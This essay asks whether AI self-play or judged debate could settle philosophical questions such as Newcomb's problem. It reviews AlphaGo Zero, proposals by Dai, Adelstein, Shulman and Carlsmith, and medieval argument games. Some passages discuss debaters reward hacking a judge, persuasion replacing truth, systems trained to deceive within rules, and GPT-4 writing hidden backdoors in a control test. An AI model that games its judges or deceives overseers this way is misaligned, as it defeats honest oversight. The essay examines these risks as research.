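# Whether Self-Play or Adversarial Debate Can Give Philosophy a Win Condition

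## How self-play works and what philosophy lacks

In self-play, a computer program improves by playing against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Researchers had already used self-play for backgammon, checkers, Othello and poker when, in 2017, the AI company DeepMind produced a Go program that trained without any human games and beat all its predecessors. If a program can surpass the best human Go players by playing itself, perhaps AI systems could surpass human philosophers by arguing with themselves. But Go has a win condition, a rule that settles who has won a finished game without further judgement. Philosophy has no such rule, so applying self-play to it requires a substitute.

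### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Both versions began by imitating the moves of human experts and then played against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the imitation stage and started from random moves.

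The program has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable parameters, θ, change slightly with each training step. It takes as input a board position s and the recent history of the game. It outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a single number v, which is a forecast of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Values of v near +1 mean a likely win, and values near −1 a likely loss.

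The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, looks ahead before every move. In the main training run it explored 1,600 continuations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each exploration starts at the current position and steps down the tree of possible replies. At every step it takes the move with the highest sum of the average forecast found so far beneath that move and a bonus, which is large when the network gives the move a high probability and the search has seldom tried it. When it reaches a position new to the tree, the program runs the network there once and adds the forecast to the averages of all the moves that led there. After the search, the program turns the number of visits to each available move into a second list of probabilities, π. π usually picks much stronger moves than p, the network's first guess, because it is based on looking ahead.

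The program chooses its moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules of Go then give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position of the game goes into storage with its π and with the z of the player who was to move. Training takes positions from this store and adjusts θ so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

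The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the forecast. If the network gave v = 0.4 for a position and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96; if the player won, it is 0.36. The second term, −πᵀ log p, multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π, so minimizing it moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those the search produced. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c. It keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps prevent the network from fitting chance features of the games it has seen.

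The better network then guides the next round of searches, which produce stronger games and therefore better training data. Of the two informative terms, one comes from the search, which improves the choice of moves, and the other comes from the game results, which measure how good the improved choice is.

Training took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

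Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removing the parts of the method specific to Go. The loss stayed the same, except that z could now also be 0, for a draw. Separate copies of the program learned each game: chess from 44 million games in nine hours, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from 24 million in twelve, and Go from 21 million in thirty-four. Some 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. Over 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still treats it as the first program that was both general and strong.

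### Where the feedback comes from

DeepMind presented this as learning without people. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program "becomes its own teacher" and described the aim as superhuman performance "with no human input". No person judged its 4.9 million games, but the program still relied on external feedback, because the rules of Go determined who won each game and neither the network nor the search could change those rules.

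Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that would have to be replaced before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game, and the list shows how much the rules contributed. Some of this knowledge is a convenience, such as the grid shape of the input and the fact that a rotated Go board is still the same position. AlphaZero managed without the rotations. But every version needed complete knowledge of the rules to generate legal moves, recognise the end of a game and score it.

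A win condition for self-play has to cover every way a game can end, including endings no sensible player would choose. The conventions people use to score Go are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories. Human players can resolve this between themselves, but a program that begins with random moves will produce many such endings. The researchers therefore trained it with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a stricter version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final board, and kept the Chinese rules for matches. Similarly, AlphaZero's designers counted any chess or shogi game that exceeded a maximum length as a draw.

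A comparison run by the AlphaGo Zero team best shows how much depends on z. They trained a second network of the same design on a database of human games to predict the experts' moves. It became better than the self-taught network at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. If Go had no rule for deciding games, agreement with experts would have been the natural measure of skill, and the weaker player would have scored higher.

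A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post that compares AlphaGo with large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word), asks where the improvement comes from in any program that is supposed to improve itself. For AlphaZero, it comes from a perfect simulator. The tree of possible games contains everything about Go, so the program gets new data about Go by computing more of the tree. A language model that learns from its own opinions, or from another model's, gets no new data about the world. At best it learns to reach quickly the conclusions it could already have worked out slowly, and the commenter expects such gains to stop after two or three rounds. This is informal reasoning, and experiments on language models that train against themselves are better evidence of how far the gains go, but the commenter's question is also worth asking about debate.

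### The same recipe applied to Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Californian physicist William Newcomb invented it; the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in a 1969 article. A being with a nearly perfect record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes before a player. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The being put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player knows all this but cannot see into the closed box, and must take either the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

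Suppose two copies of a language model debate a philosophical question in the manner of AlphaGo Zero. The position s is the question plus everything the debaters have said so far. A move is the next statement, and a language model can supply probabilities p over possible statements. The search can also run, because trying out a reply only requires adding it to the transcript. In this respect philosophy is more like Go than most subjects are. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives as one reason for optimism that philosophy is a priori, so work on it needs no contact with the physical world and could go quickly. The game can end after a fixed number of statements, such as ten per side.

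The debate might open with the two arguments in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*. The first debater points out that people who take only the closed box tend to leave rich, people who take both tend to leave poor, and it is better to be rich. The second replies that the being has already made its prediction, so nothing the player does now can change whether the closed box is full, and leaving the open box behind throws away $1,000. The first asks why, if this reasoning is so good, the people who follow it end up with so little. The second answers that the being has chosen to reward irrational people, which is unfortunate for rational people but no reason to give up the $1,000. After ten statements each, the game ends and the program has to fill in z.

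A philosophical debate has no result to use as z in the loss. The last term, c‖θ‖², is unaffected. The middle term, −πᵀ log p, can still be computed, but π comes from a search that averages the forecasts v, and v was supposed to become accurate by being trained against z. In Go, the search also reaches finished games near the end of play and scores them by the rules, but a finished debate has no score either. Without z, the network would therefore learn to imitate a search guided by its own untested forecasts. Replacing z with the program's own forecast doesn't help, because the first term becomes (v − v)², which is zero for every position whatever the forecast, and training has nothing to correct.

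Newcomb's problem can be scored in money, but two equally simple scoring rules favor opposite answers. If the being is right 99 times in 100, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000, so one-boxing always wins if the debate goes to the policy that earns more over many plays. The other rule holds the contents of the closed box fixed and compares what the two acts bring in. Under this rule, two-boxing always wins by $1,000. Self-play under either rule would produce a strong debater for one side, but it would teach us nothing about Newcomb's problem, because two-boxers already admit that one-boxers end up richer and the dispute is over which rule measures rational choice.

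Polling philosophers does not produce a z either. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 31.19 per cent accepted or leaned towards one-boxing. A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, adds that 39 per cent favoured two-boxing, and that among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent one. Someone who defers to specialists will take the decision theorists' figures as support for two-boxing, while the post takes them to show that decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong". Agreement with experts can be measured here, as in the Go comparison, but it is the only measure available, and no match can be played afterwards that could show it to be misleading.

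### Rules, the world and judges

A z can come from three places, and much confusion about self-play for philosophy arises from treating them as one.

In Go and chess, the rules define what counts as winning, so they cannot be wrong about who won. Checking the result takes no skill, and even a program that plays terribly can score a finished board correctly. Arithmetic and formal proof are similar, since a computer can verify each step.

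The result can also come from events in the world. The commenter on *Planning in LLMs* imagines a language model that adds a hypothesis to its tree of arguments, for instance that a certain drug would raise the survival rate of certain cancer patients by ten percentage points, and has it tested in a trial. Forecasts of elections or prices can be checked in a similar way. Such results are slower and more expensive to get than the score of a Go game, and a single trial may mislead. But like the score of a Go game, they can contradict the opinion of everyone involved, which is the property that matters most for training.

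A judge can also declare the winner, as in a debating competition or an essay prize. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes this for debates between AI systems. It suggests that the two debaters could learn by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, with a human naming the winner, but cautions that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at correct statements. A judge can always supply a number, so the loss is computable again. But that number records the judge's decision, and checking whether the judge tends to be right requires known correct answers. Tests of debate have mostly used questions with such answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, notes in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the answers in those tests were clearly right or wrong, whereas elsewhere matters can be very grey.

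A single dispute can draw on all of these. In Newcomb's problem, observation would settle whether one-boxers leave richer, if anyone could build the predictor. Arithmetic shows that two-boxing brings $1,000 more for any given contents of the closed box. The parties agree on both points but disagree about which should guide a rational person, and for now they have only judgement to go on.

Philosophy may always have some questions of this kind left over. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests, as one of several views of the subject, that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no other established method. If so, a question would stop counting as philosophical once people agreed on a test for it, and a general win condition for philosophy would be nearly a contradiction in terms. But this description may well be too narrow, and even a partial test could be very useful.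 The question is therefore whether formal argument games, judged debate, or judges calibrated on questions with known answers can help the right side win philosophical disputes more often. If a judge decides the result, does the contest add anything to what the judge could already tell?

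## The objection that a judge brings the missing signal back

The objection is that naming a judge only moves the problem from the game to the judge, even though the rest of the AlphaZero recipe can then run as before. The argument has five premises.

Premise 1: Self-play improves a system only at what the score of its finished games measures.

Premise 2: No rule scores a finished philosophical debate, so the score has to come from a judge.

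Premise 3: The judge's verdict is either a stand-in for the right answer or is itself the aim of the training.

Premise 4: If the judge's verdict is a stand-in for the right answer, training leads towards right answers only where the verdicts match them. Checking whether they match requires known right answers, which philosophy lacks.

Premise 5: If the aim is only to win the judge's verdict, the training signal matches the aim exactly, but training then rewards skill in persuading the judge.

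Conclusion: Adding a judge does not give philosophy a win condition that anyone could know to track being right.

The argument is only that nobody could find out whether a judge is reliable. Some judge may in fact be reliable, and training against it would work. The inability to check matters more than usual in self-play, because training changes the arguments that the judge has to assess. Suppose a judge picks the right side in 70 of 100 debates between untrained debaters. The 30 mistakes earn the debaters the same reward as the 70 correct verdicts, so over many games the debaters will learn to produce more of whatever caused the mistakes. The judge's accuracy may then no longer be 70%, and without known answers nobody can measure it. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted the signal to measure.

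The argument also applies only to training by contest. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the advent of writing did. None of the five premises bears on that claim, because philosophers who use a tool can still judge the results themselves.

Premise 1 is true of AlphaGo Zero, but systems sometimes acquire abilities they were never scored on. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein points out that evolution selected people for reproduction, not for getting Newcomb's problem right, yet people can do philosophy. Very intelligent AI systems might also become good at philosophy as a by-product. Adelstein calls this a live possibility but gives a reason to doubt it. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs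 consistent with one another, so a system that starts from wrong beliefs could end up consistently wrong. And if the ability did come from other training, the debates would not have produced it, so this possibility does not support philosophical self-play.

Adelstein also doubts that people can know only what they can check. In his view, people know that stars which have passed out of the observable universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age, although no observation could confirm either. That seems right, but almost nobody disputes these claims. He also says he knows the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability and memory loss on which philosophers disagree, but people who give the other answer can say the same. Settled philosophical questions could still serve as a small test for a judge, but a language model has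 probably read the settled answers, so a good score might show only that it remembers them.

### Wei Dai's account of philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency, has written about this problem for years. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he explains why he expects philosophy to be hard to capture in a scoring rule. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works.

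Dai observes that a proof settles any debate in mathematics. He likens this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however long they take to find. People may need a couple more rounds to find and fix flaws in a proof, but then the debate is over. Philosophy looks to him like a debate with no last round, in which people propose ideas, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments, and have to judge the proposals using arguments that are themselves in dispute. He writes that potentially no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical problem.

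If so, any cut-off is arbitrary, including the limit of ten statements per side in the imagined debate on Newcomb's problem. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published short counterexamples in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. A judge scoring a debate about the definition in 1962 could reasonably have named its defender the winner, and most philosophers today would call that verdict wrong.

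Dai also compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. The ordinary kind prints its answer and stops, but a General Turing Machine can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it makes only finitely many changes and the last version is correct, even if it runs forever.

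No ordinary Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. A General Turing Machine can print "no", start the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops. The machine's final answer is right for every program, but someone who sees "no" cannot tell whether it will change. If philosophy works this way, people could converge on the truth without ever knowing they had reached it. Self-play needs a point at which the answer is known in order to score a game.

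Finally, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate the ones they already have, and past arguments change an internal state that nobody can observe, which affects what they propose next and how they evaluate it. For instance, a philosopher who has absorbed Gettier's cases will check every later definition of knowledge for lucky true beliefs.

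In judged self-play, researchers would train a model to imitate human evaluations, then search for the arguments that the model rates highest, perhaps with safeguards against inputs that fool it. Dai grants that there is some chance of this working out well. But he worries that it discards the way people propose arguments and update their hidden state, and that without a deeper understanding of philosophy nobody can be confident that this loss won't lead to disaster, especially in the long run. He does not explain how the failure would happen, but there is a possible explanation. A search for high ratings will find arguments unlike any that people would have proposed, so the evaluator will have to judge arguments far from its training examples. An evaluator that never updates will also apply the standards from when it was trained to arguments that ought to have changed those standards. Dai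 thinks it would be very hard to learn the missing parts as well, because there are few examples of original philosophical ideas to learn from and the hidden state cannot be observed.

These are comparisons, and the historical record also fits other explanations. Philosophers may have disagreed for so long because the questions are hard, because some have no answer, or because philosophers are bad at answering them. A commenter on Dai's essay takes the last view and says that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out problems that a science can then solve, but bad at finding answers. If that is correct, a judge who rewards answers is rewarding the wrong kind of work.

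Another commenter suggested replacing the missing score with agreement. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, check them against human reasoning that the models had not seen, and act on conclusions that were acceptable according to most of the models. Dai replied that this could easily miss errors, because every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet recognised. He thought it much less risky to put excellent researchers and philosophers somewhere safe, without time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate.

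### The escalating ladder

Adelstein's essay includes a plan that starts from the claim that people recognise good philosophy better than they produce it. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to match him. Judged debate depends on a similar gap, since a judge may understand a flaw once a debater points it out, even if the judge would never have found it.

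The "escalating ladder" uses the gap repeatedly. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on them, and developers adjust the systems to score higher. If the philosophers can assess work somewhat above their own level, this produces a system better than most of them. That system grades its successor, the successor grades the next one, and each generation improves up to the highest level its graders can assess.

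The graders are supposed to mark competence, not conclusions. A grader who favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem should still give a high mark to a well-argued case for taking one, and should penalise a conclusion only when it shows that the reasoning went badly wrong, as when a system concludes that the Earth is flat. This keeps the graders' opinions out of the training signal, but it also means that high marks cannot show which conclusion is right. Adelstein relies on convergence for that. Developers would train several different systems this way and trust them on the subjects where they come to agree. He concedes that they may not agree, since the ideal Kantian, who derives morality from duty, may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, who derives it from total welfare. He also concedes that the gap between recognising and producing may close at some level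 of ability, though he would be a bit surprised if it closed abruptly, since the gap persists in other fields.

But in those other fields, something besides the graders' impressions confirms the gap. A weak chess player finds out that her opponent is stronger by losing. A mathematician who could never have found a proof can check each line of it. Readers who admire Parfit have mainly the agreement of other readers to go on. In a comment under his *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai says that people often can't recognise good philosophy, citing the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers. His example assumes that one-boxing is right, which most decision theorists would deny, but the survey figures support a version of his point that doesn't depend on that assumption. Whichever answer is right, at least a fifth of the decision theorists surveyed reject it after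 years of exposure to the arguments.

Errors can also build up from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation has a 90 per cent chance of preferring the better philosopher among its possible successors, errors are independent, and a ladder that goes wrong never recovers. After ten generations, the chance that the ladder is still on course is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Real ladders might recover, or might lose reliability faster as the work moves further from anything people can follow. Fin Moorhouse, interviewing Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubts that recursive self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires, and the two discuss whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

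Convergence gives some protection against error, but how much depends on how independent the systems are. Five systems that start from the same human writing and use similar human graders may agree because they inherited the same mistake.

### Carl Shulman's plan

Adelstein thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad approaches to reasoning. The systems might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, or in whether they prefer simple theories or insist on fitting every piece of data. The developers would compare them in verifiable domains, such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. In self-play, that system would be a judge whose record people could inspect.

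Shulman described the idea to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast. He starts from a technique in which developers write rules in ordinary language and a model assesses whether an answer follows them. Here the rules would be about good reasoning, such as drawing only valid inferences and asking whether one would accept the same argument if the political interests were reversed. Researchers would measure how each rule affects accuracy on questions with knowable answers and keep a small, simple set. The set should be small because a rule book big enough to list the answer to every question could score perfectly without containing any method for working the answers out. The last term in AlphaGo Zero's loss matters for the same reason.

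Developers would then train a system to deceive while obeying all the rules, and would strengthen the rules until a deceiver fails where an honest system succeeds. In an early attempt at something similar, Redwood Research had GPT-4 try to write programs with hidden backdoors and tested procedures for getting working code without letting the backdoors through. Shulman says they made some incremental progress. As a last check before moving on to philosophy, he would try the methods on old problems that looked hard at the time, such as whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics.

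Changes of method can make research much more accurate. Shulman's main example is the Registered Report, for which a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its proposed design and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. He says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, whereas the results of Registered Reports hold up about as well as their authors claim. The rule doesn't depend on the study's subject, and the plan needs that kind of generality.

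The proposal's success depends on whether the best methods for checkable questions are also best for uncheckable ones. Adelstein admits that they may not be. Reasoning in verifiable domains might consist mostly of fitting simple theories to data, while ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions. A small rule set leaves little room for such intuitions, but the set has to be small to prevent cheating.

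Selection also can't separate methods that do equally well. Two constitutions might forecast elections and prove theorems with identical success but adopt the two rival scoring rules for Newcomb's problem. Their records would give no reason to prefer either, and more data would help only if some checkable question depended on the difference. Relevant data is also scarcer than one might expect. As Shulman notes, a program can generate millions of Go games, but there is only one history. Learning whether a recession came in 2008 also reveals something about unemployment and health in those years, so large events yield few independent tests. Forecasts about the separate lives of a million workers are plentiful, but they seem to have little bearing on questions about time or rational choice.

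Dai's old field also gives some reason for doubt. Work in cryptography and security takes intelligence and care, yet as far as he can tell, most people who do it are not particularly good at philosophy. He may be right, but he is relying on his own judgement of who is good at philosophy, and the reliability of that kind of judgement is in question.

The plan could still accomplish a lot. Shulman points out that disputes about values often contain false claims of fact. Opponents of letting women into certain professions used to argue that women did not want to enter them, but that would not explain why women needed to be barred. Good general reasoning removes arguments like that, whether or not it can settle the rest of the dispute. Newcomb's problem, however, contains no false claims of fact to remove.

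### Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy as a science

Dai's account makes philosophy look very unlike the sciences. Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic, thinks the difference is exaggerated. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, summarises his position. He holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural one. Philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophers study knowledge or parthood themselves and not just the words for them, as ornithologists study birds. Progress comes from thousands of people making small contributions. Williamson usually argues for this view by taking a supposed difference and showing that it misdescribes philosophy or the sciences,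 or is minor.

Two of these claims suggest that philosophy could be automated. If the methods of philosophy overlap heavily with those of the sciences, a system that can do science should be able to do philosophy too. And if progress is incremental, many copies of the system can work on small problems in parallel, without waiting for a genius. The post nevertheless ends by tentatively favouring the view of Dai, who said in 2023 that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for science and philosophy, since people seem to make progress in the two by rather different means.

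A commenter on the post asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand how it works so much less well than they understand the others. Science has a rough formal model in Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every computable hypothesis and favouring simpler ones. Mathematics has logic and set theory. Both models are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. The sciences did make progress for centuries before anyone formalised them, as a defender of Williamson might answer, but a training run needs a signal that can be computed now.

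The objection would still stand even if Williamson were entirely right, because it depends on whether a rule or an observation settles results, and that varies among the sciences. Mathematical proofs can be checked line by line, while a historian's explanation of why an empire fell is tested mostly by the judgement of other historians. Philosophy could be an ordinary science and still resemble history in this respect. The argument for automation begins with an AI that can already do science, and such an AI will probably have learned much of what it knows from proofs, experiments and programs whose results could be checked. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to questions without such checks, and Shulman's plan faces the same uncertainty.

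### Joe Carlsmith and human-like philosophy

The replies so far accept that the judge's verdict is a proxy for something else. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) gives a reason to think it may be a proxy for something more accessible. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He describes philosophy as, in part, a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes an analysis, tests it against intuitions about particular cases, and revises one or both until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium.

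Carlsmith suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept. Different ways of refining our existing moral practices may give different answers about whether medical experiments on pigs are morally acceptable, for example, and we may care about following a particular way because it is ours. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks ethics is the clearest case but expects the same to be true elsewhere, for instance when we ask whether a concept survives a change in our scientific picture of the world.

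This weakens premise 3, which treats the right answer and the verdict as separate things. If the right answer partly consists in what people would endorse after reflection, then a thoughtful person's verdict is a sample of what makes the answer right. A verdict at the end of a ten-statement debate is still not a verdict after reflection, so it remains a proxy, but for a fact about people rather than something wholly independent of them.

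Persuasion can still affect the verdict, in a way Carlsmith himself describes when discussing manipulation. A highly capable AI may be able to tell that a person will give answer A or answer B depending on how it presents a question. It is then unclear which answer the person would endorse on reflection. A debater trained to win will pick the presentation that favours its side, so the judge's endorsement will depend partly on that choice. Ruling out such verdicts requires an account of which influences are manipulative, and Carlsmith considers our current understanding of that quite undeveloped.

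Forecasts and arguments about the safety of new technology are also hard to check, but people can at least grade shorter-term forecasts or lower-stakes cases. He says that philosophy, and above all ethics, never provides this kind of empirical feedback, and that its points of consensus feel much less like ground truth. He nevertheless expects progress from familiar tools. Developers can collect excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, use people's ability to evaluate reasoning they could not have produced, inspect how systems reach their conclusions, and apply scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. He expects advanced systems to become able to do human-like philosophy by default, and thinks it will be harder to get them to actually do it.

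Dai replied in a comment that human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive to collect and rest on no foundation that anyone can ultimately trust, and it is unclear to him whether existing or foreseeable tools can solve this. Human evaluations also seem unsafe to him when a superhuman system is optimising against them, which is premise 5 applied to human judges. He finds the published results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expects philosophy to pose special difficulties for it. An AI might also look competent at philosophy while lacking important parts of what human philosophers do, at least in the time available. Dai fears that if developers then had systems that surpassed people in most fields but lagged in philosophy, it would be too late to stop.

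In his remaining answer, he objects to the idea of human-like philosophy itself. He argues that people disagree so much, even within a single tradition such as analytic philosophy, that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AI systems somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He writes that different people might endorse different philosophies even after reflection, and he compares the question of whose philosophy to use with the question of whose wishes an AI should follow. He deliberately leaves it open. Self-play may therefore have as many win conditions as there are ways of reflecting, and a system trained on one of them would have won only by the standards of the people who share it.

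### Realism and anti-realism

The strength of the objection depends on what philosophical truth is. Realists about a subject hold that it has facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist about ethics, premise 4 applies in full, because the judge may be wrong about cruelty and nobody has an independent way to check.

Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts, but they disagree about what follows. Some say that moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions. Adelstein argues that AI systems could discover truths of this kind more easily, because one could verify what people would care about in given circumstances. That is true in principle, but nobody can create the ideal conditions, and under any others a skilled persuader could sway the result. Others say that there is no right answer at all. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*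 suggests that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and Dai replies that this is definitely a possibility. If so, the judge could not miss the right answer, but the contest would also be pointless, because a system that won every debate would not have discovered anything.

Adelstein notes that whether God exists does not depend on our attitudes, even if the wrongness of lying does, so one answer cannot settle the matter for all of philosophy. Moreover, the claim that moral facts depend on our attitudes is a philosophical claim that no observation confirms, so anyone who relies on it to escape premise 4 is already trusting an unchecked judgement.

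### What each reply needs to be true

The ladder works only if judges can pick the better of two arguments even when they could not have written either, and even when the arguer has been trained to please them. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by giving a weak judge debates between stronger systems and measuring how often it picks the right side. Adelstein's use of convergence also requires that separately trained systems make different mistakes, which can be tested on the same kind of question.

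Shulman's plan works only if the ranking of methods on checkable questions also holds for uncheckable ones. No experiment can show that directly, but researchers could select methods on mathematics alone and test whether the same ones do best in forecasting. If they didn't, there would be little reason to expect them to do best in ethics. Even if they did, researchers would still need to argue that the ranking extends to uncheckable questions. The reply drawn from Williamson depends on the same transfer, unless philosophy has checks of its own. One place to look for such checks is formal argument games, where the rules determine the winner.

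Carlsmith's reply works only if people's considered views are fairly stable, so that someone who hears the same arguments in a different order, or from a more gifted speaker, reaches roughly the same conclusion. If the conclusion depends on the speaker, the verdict reflects the speaker's skill. Evidence on this can come from human debates as well as AI ones, because people have long argued in front of judges.

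## Argument games whose rules decide the winner

Arguments can have a true win condition in dialogue games, where a proponent defends a thesis against an opponent under fixed rules. In the oldest kind, the opponent asks questions about the thesis, and the proponent loses by contradicting himself. A spectator can check for a contradiction without deciding who argued more persuasively or whether the thesis is true.

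### Aristotle's questioner and answerer

In Greek debates of this kind, an answerer took up a thesis and a questioner put statements to him one at a time, which he usually granted or denied. If she could derive the opposite of the thesis from the statements he granted, he had to grant that too and was refuted. Aristotle says in *Topics* that the questioner should make the answerer utter "the most extravagant paradoxes" that follow from his position, while the answerer should try to make the position, rather than himself, look responsible for them. He also advises the answerer to attack a thesis alone before defending it against someone else, which is a little like self-play.

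Aristotle distinguished winning a contest of argument from inquiring into a question. In a competition, he says, the questioner tries by all means to appear to affect the other person, and the answerer tries to appear unaffected. He wrote that for people who argue in order to examine a question together, there were "as yet no articulate rules" about what the answerer should aim at.

### Obligationes

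Logicians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries made the game much stricter. They called it an obligatio, after the duties that one player takes on, and it had nothing to do with ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes the commonest kind, the positio. The opponent opens by "positing" a statement, the positum, which is typically false. If the respondent admits it, he must uphold it until the game ends. The opponent then proposes further statements, and the respondent has to concede, deny or doubt each one. Under the rules of Walter Burley, which were more or less the standard ones, his reply depends on what has gone before:

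1. He must concede a statement that follows from the positum, together with everything he has conceded and the opposites of everything he has denied.
2. He must deny a statement whose opposite follows from these.
3. If neither follows, the statement is "irrelevant" and he must answer from his own knowledge. He concedes it if he knows it is true, denies it if he knows it is false, and otherwise doubts it.

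The game stops when the opponent says "Cedat tempus" ("time is up"). In the version that *Paul of Venice on Obligations* describes, it also stops, and the respondent fails, as soon as he grants something inconsistent with the statement he agreed to uphold or breaks another rule.

Suppose the positum is "Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania". The opponent proposes that Atlanta is south of the Mason–Dixon Line, which forms Pennsylvania's southern border. The positum implies nothing about this, and the respondent knows it is true, so he concedes it. The opponent then proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. This now follows, so he concedes it as well.

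If the opponent proposes the same two statements in the opposite order, the respondent has to deny both. He must deny that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line, because nothing yet implies it and he knows it is false. That denial then forces him to deny that Atlanta is south of the line, although it is. He has followed the rules perfectly in both games but given opposite answers to the same statements.

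The opponent can also make the respondent concede almost any absurdity. After the same positum, he proposes "Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania, or the moon is made of cheese". The first half is true, so the whole statement is true and the respondent must concede it. But the positum contradicts the first half, so when the opponent next proposes that the moon is made of cheese, the respondent must concede that too. He still hasn't lost, because he hasn't contradicted himself. If the respondent knows the positum is false, the trick works for every statement consistent with it.

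Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, changed one rule so that only the positum, and not earlier answers, determines whether a statement is relevant. The order of the statements then makes no difference, and the respondent never has to answer the same statement in two ways, as he sometimes must under Burley's rules. But suppose that a man sitting in Oxford admits the positum "You are in Rome or you are running". He must concede it when the opponent proposes it again. He must also concede "You are not in Rome" and "You are not running", because both are true and neither conflicts with the positum alone. He has then conceded three statements that cannot all be true. Under Burley's rules, he would have denied the last because it conflicts with the positum and his earlier answer taken together.

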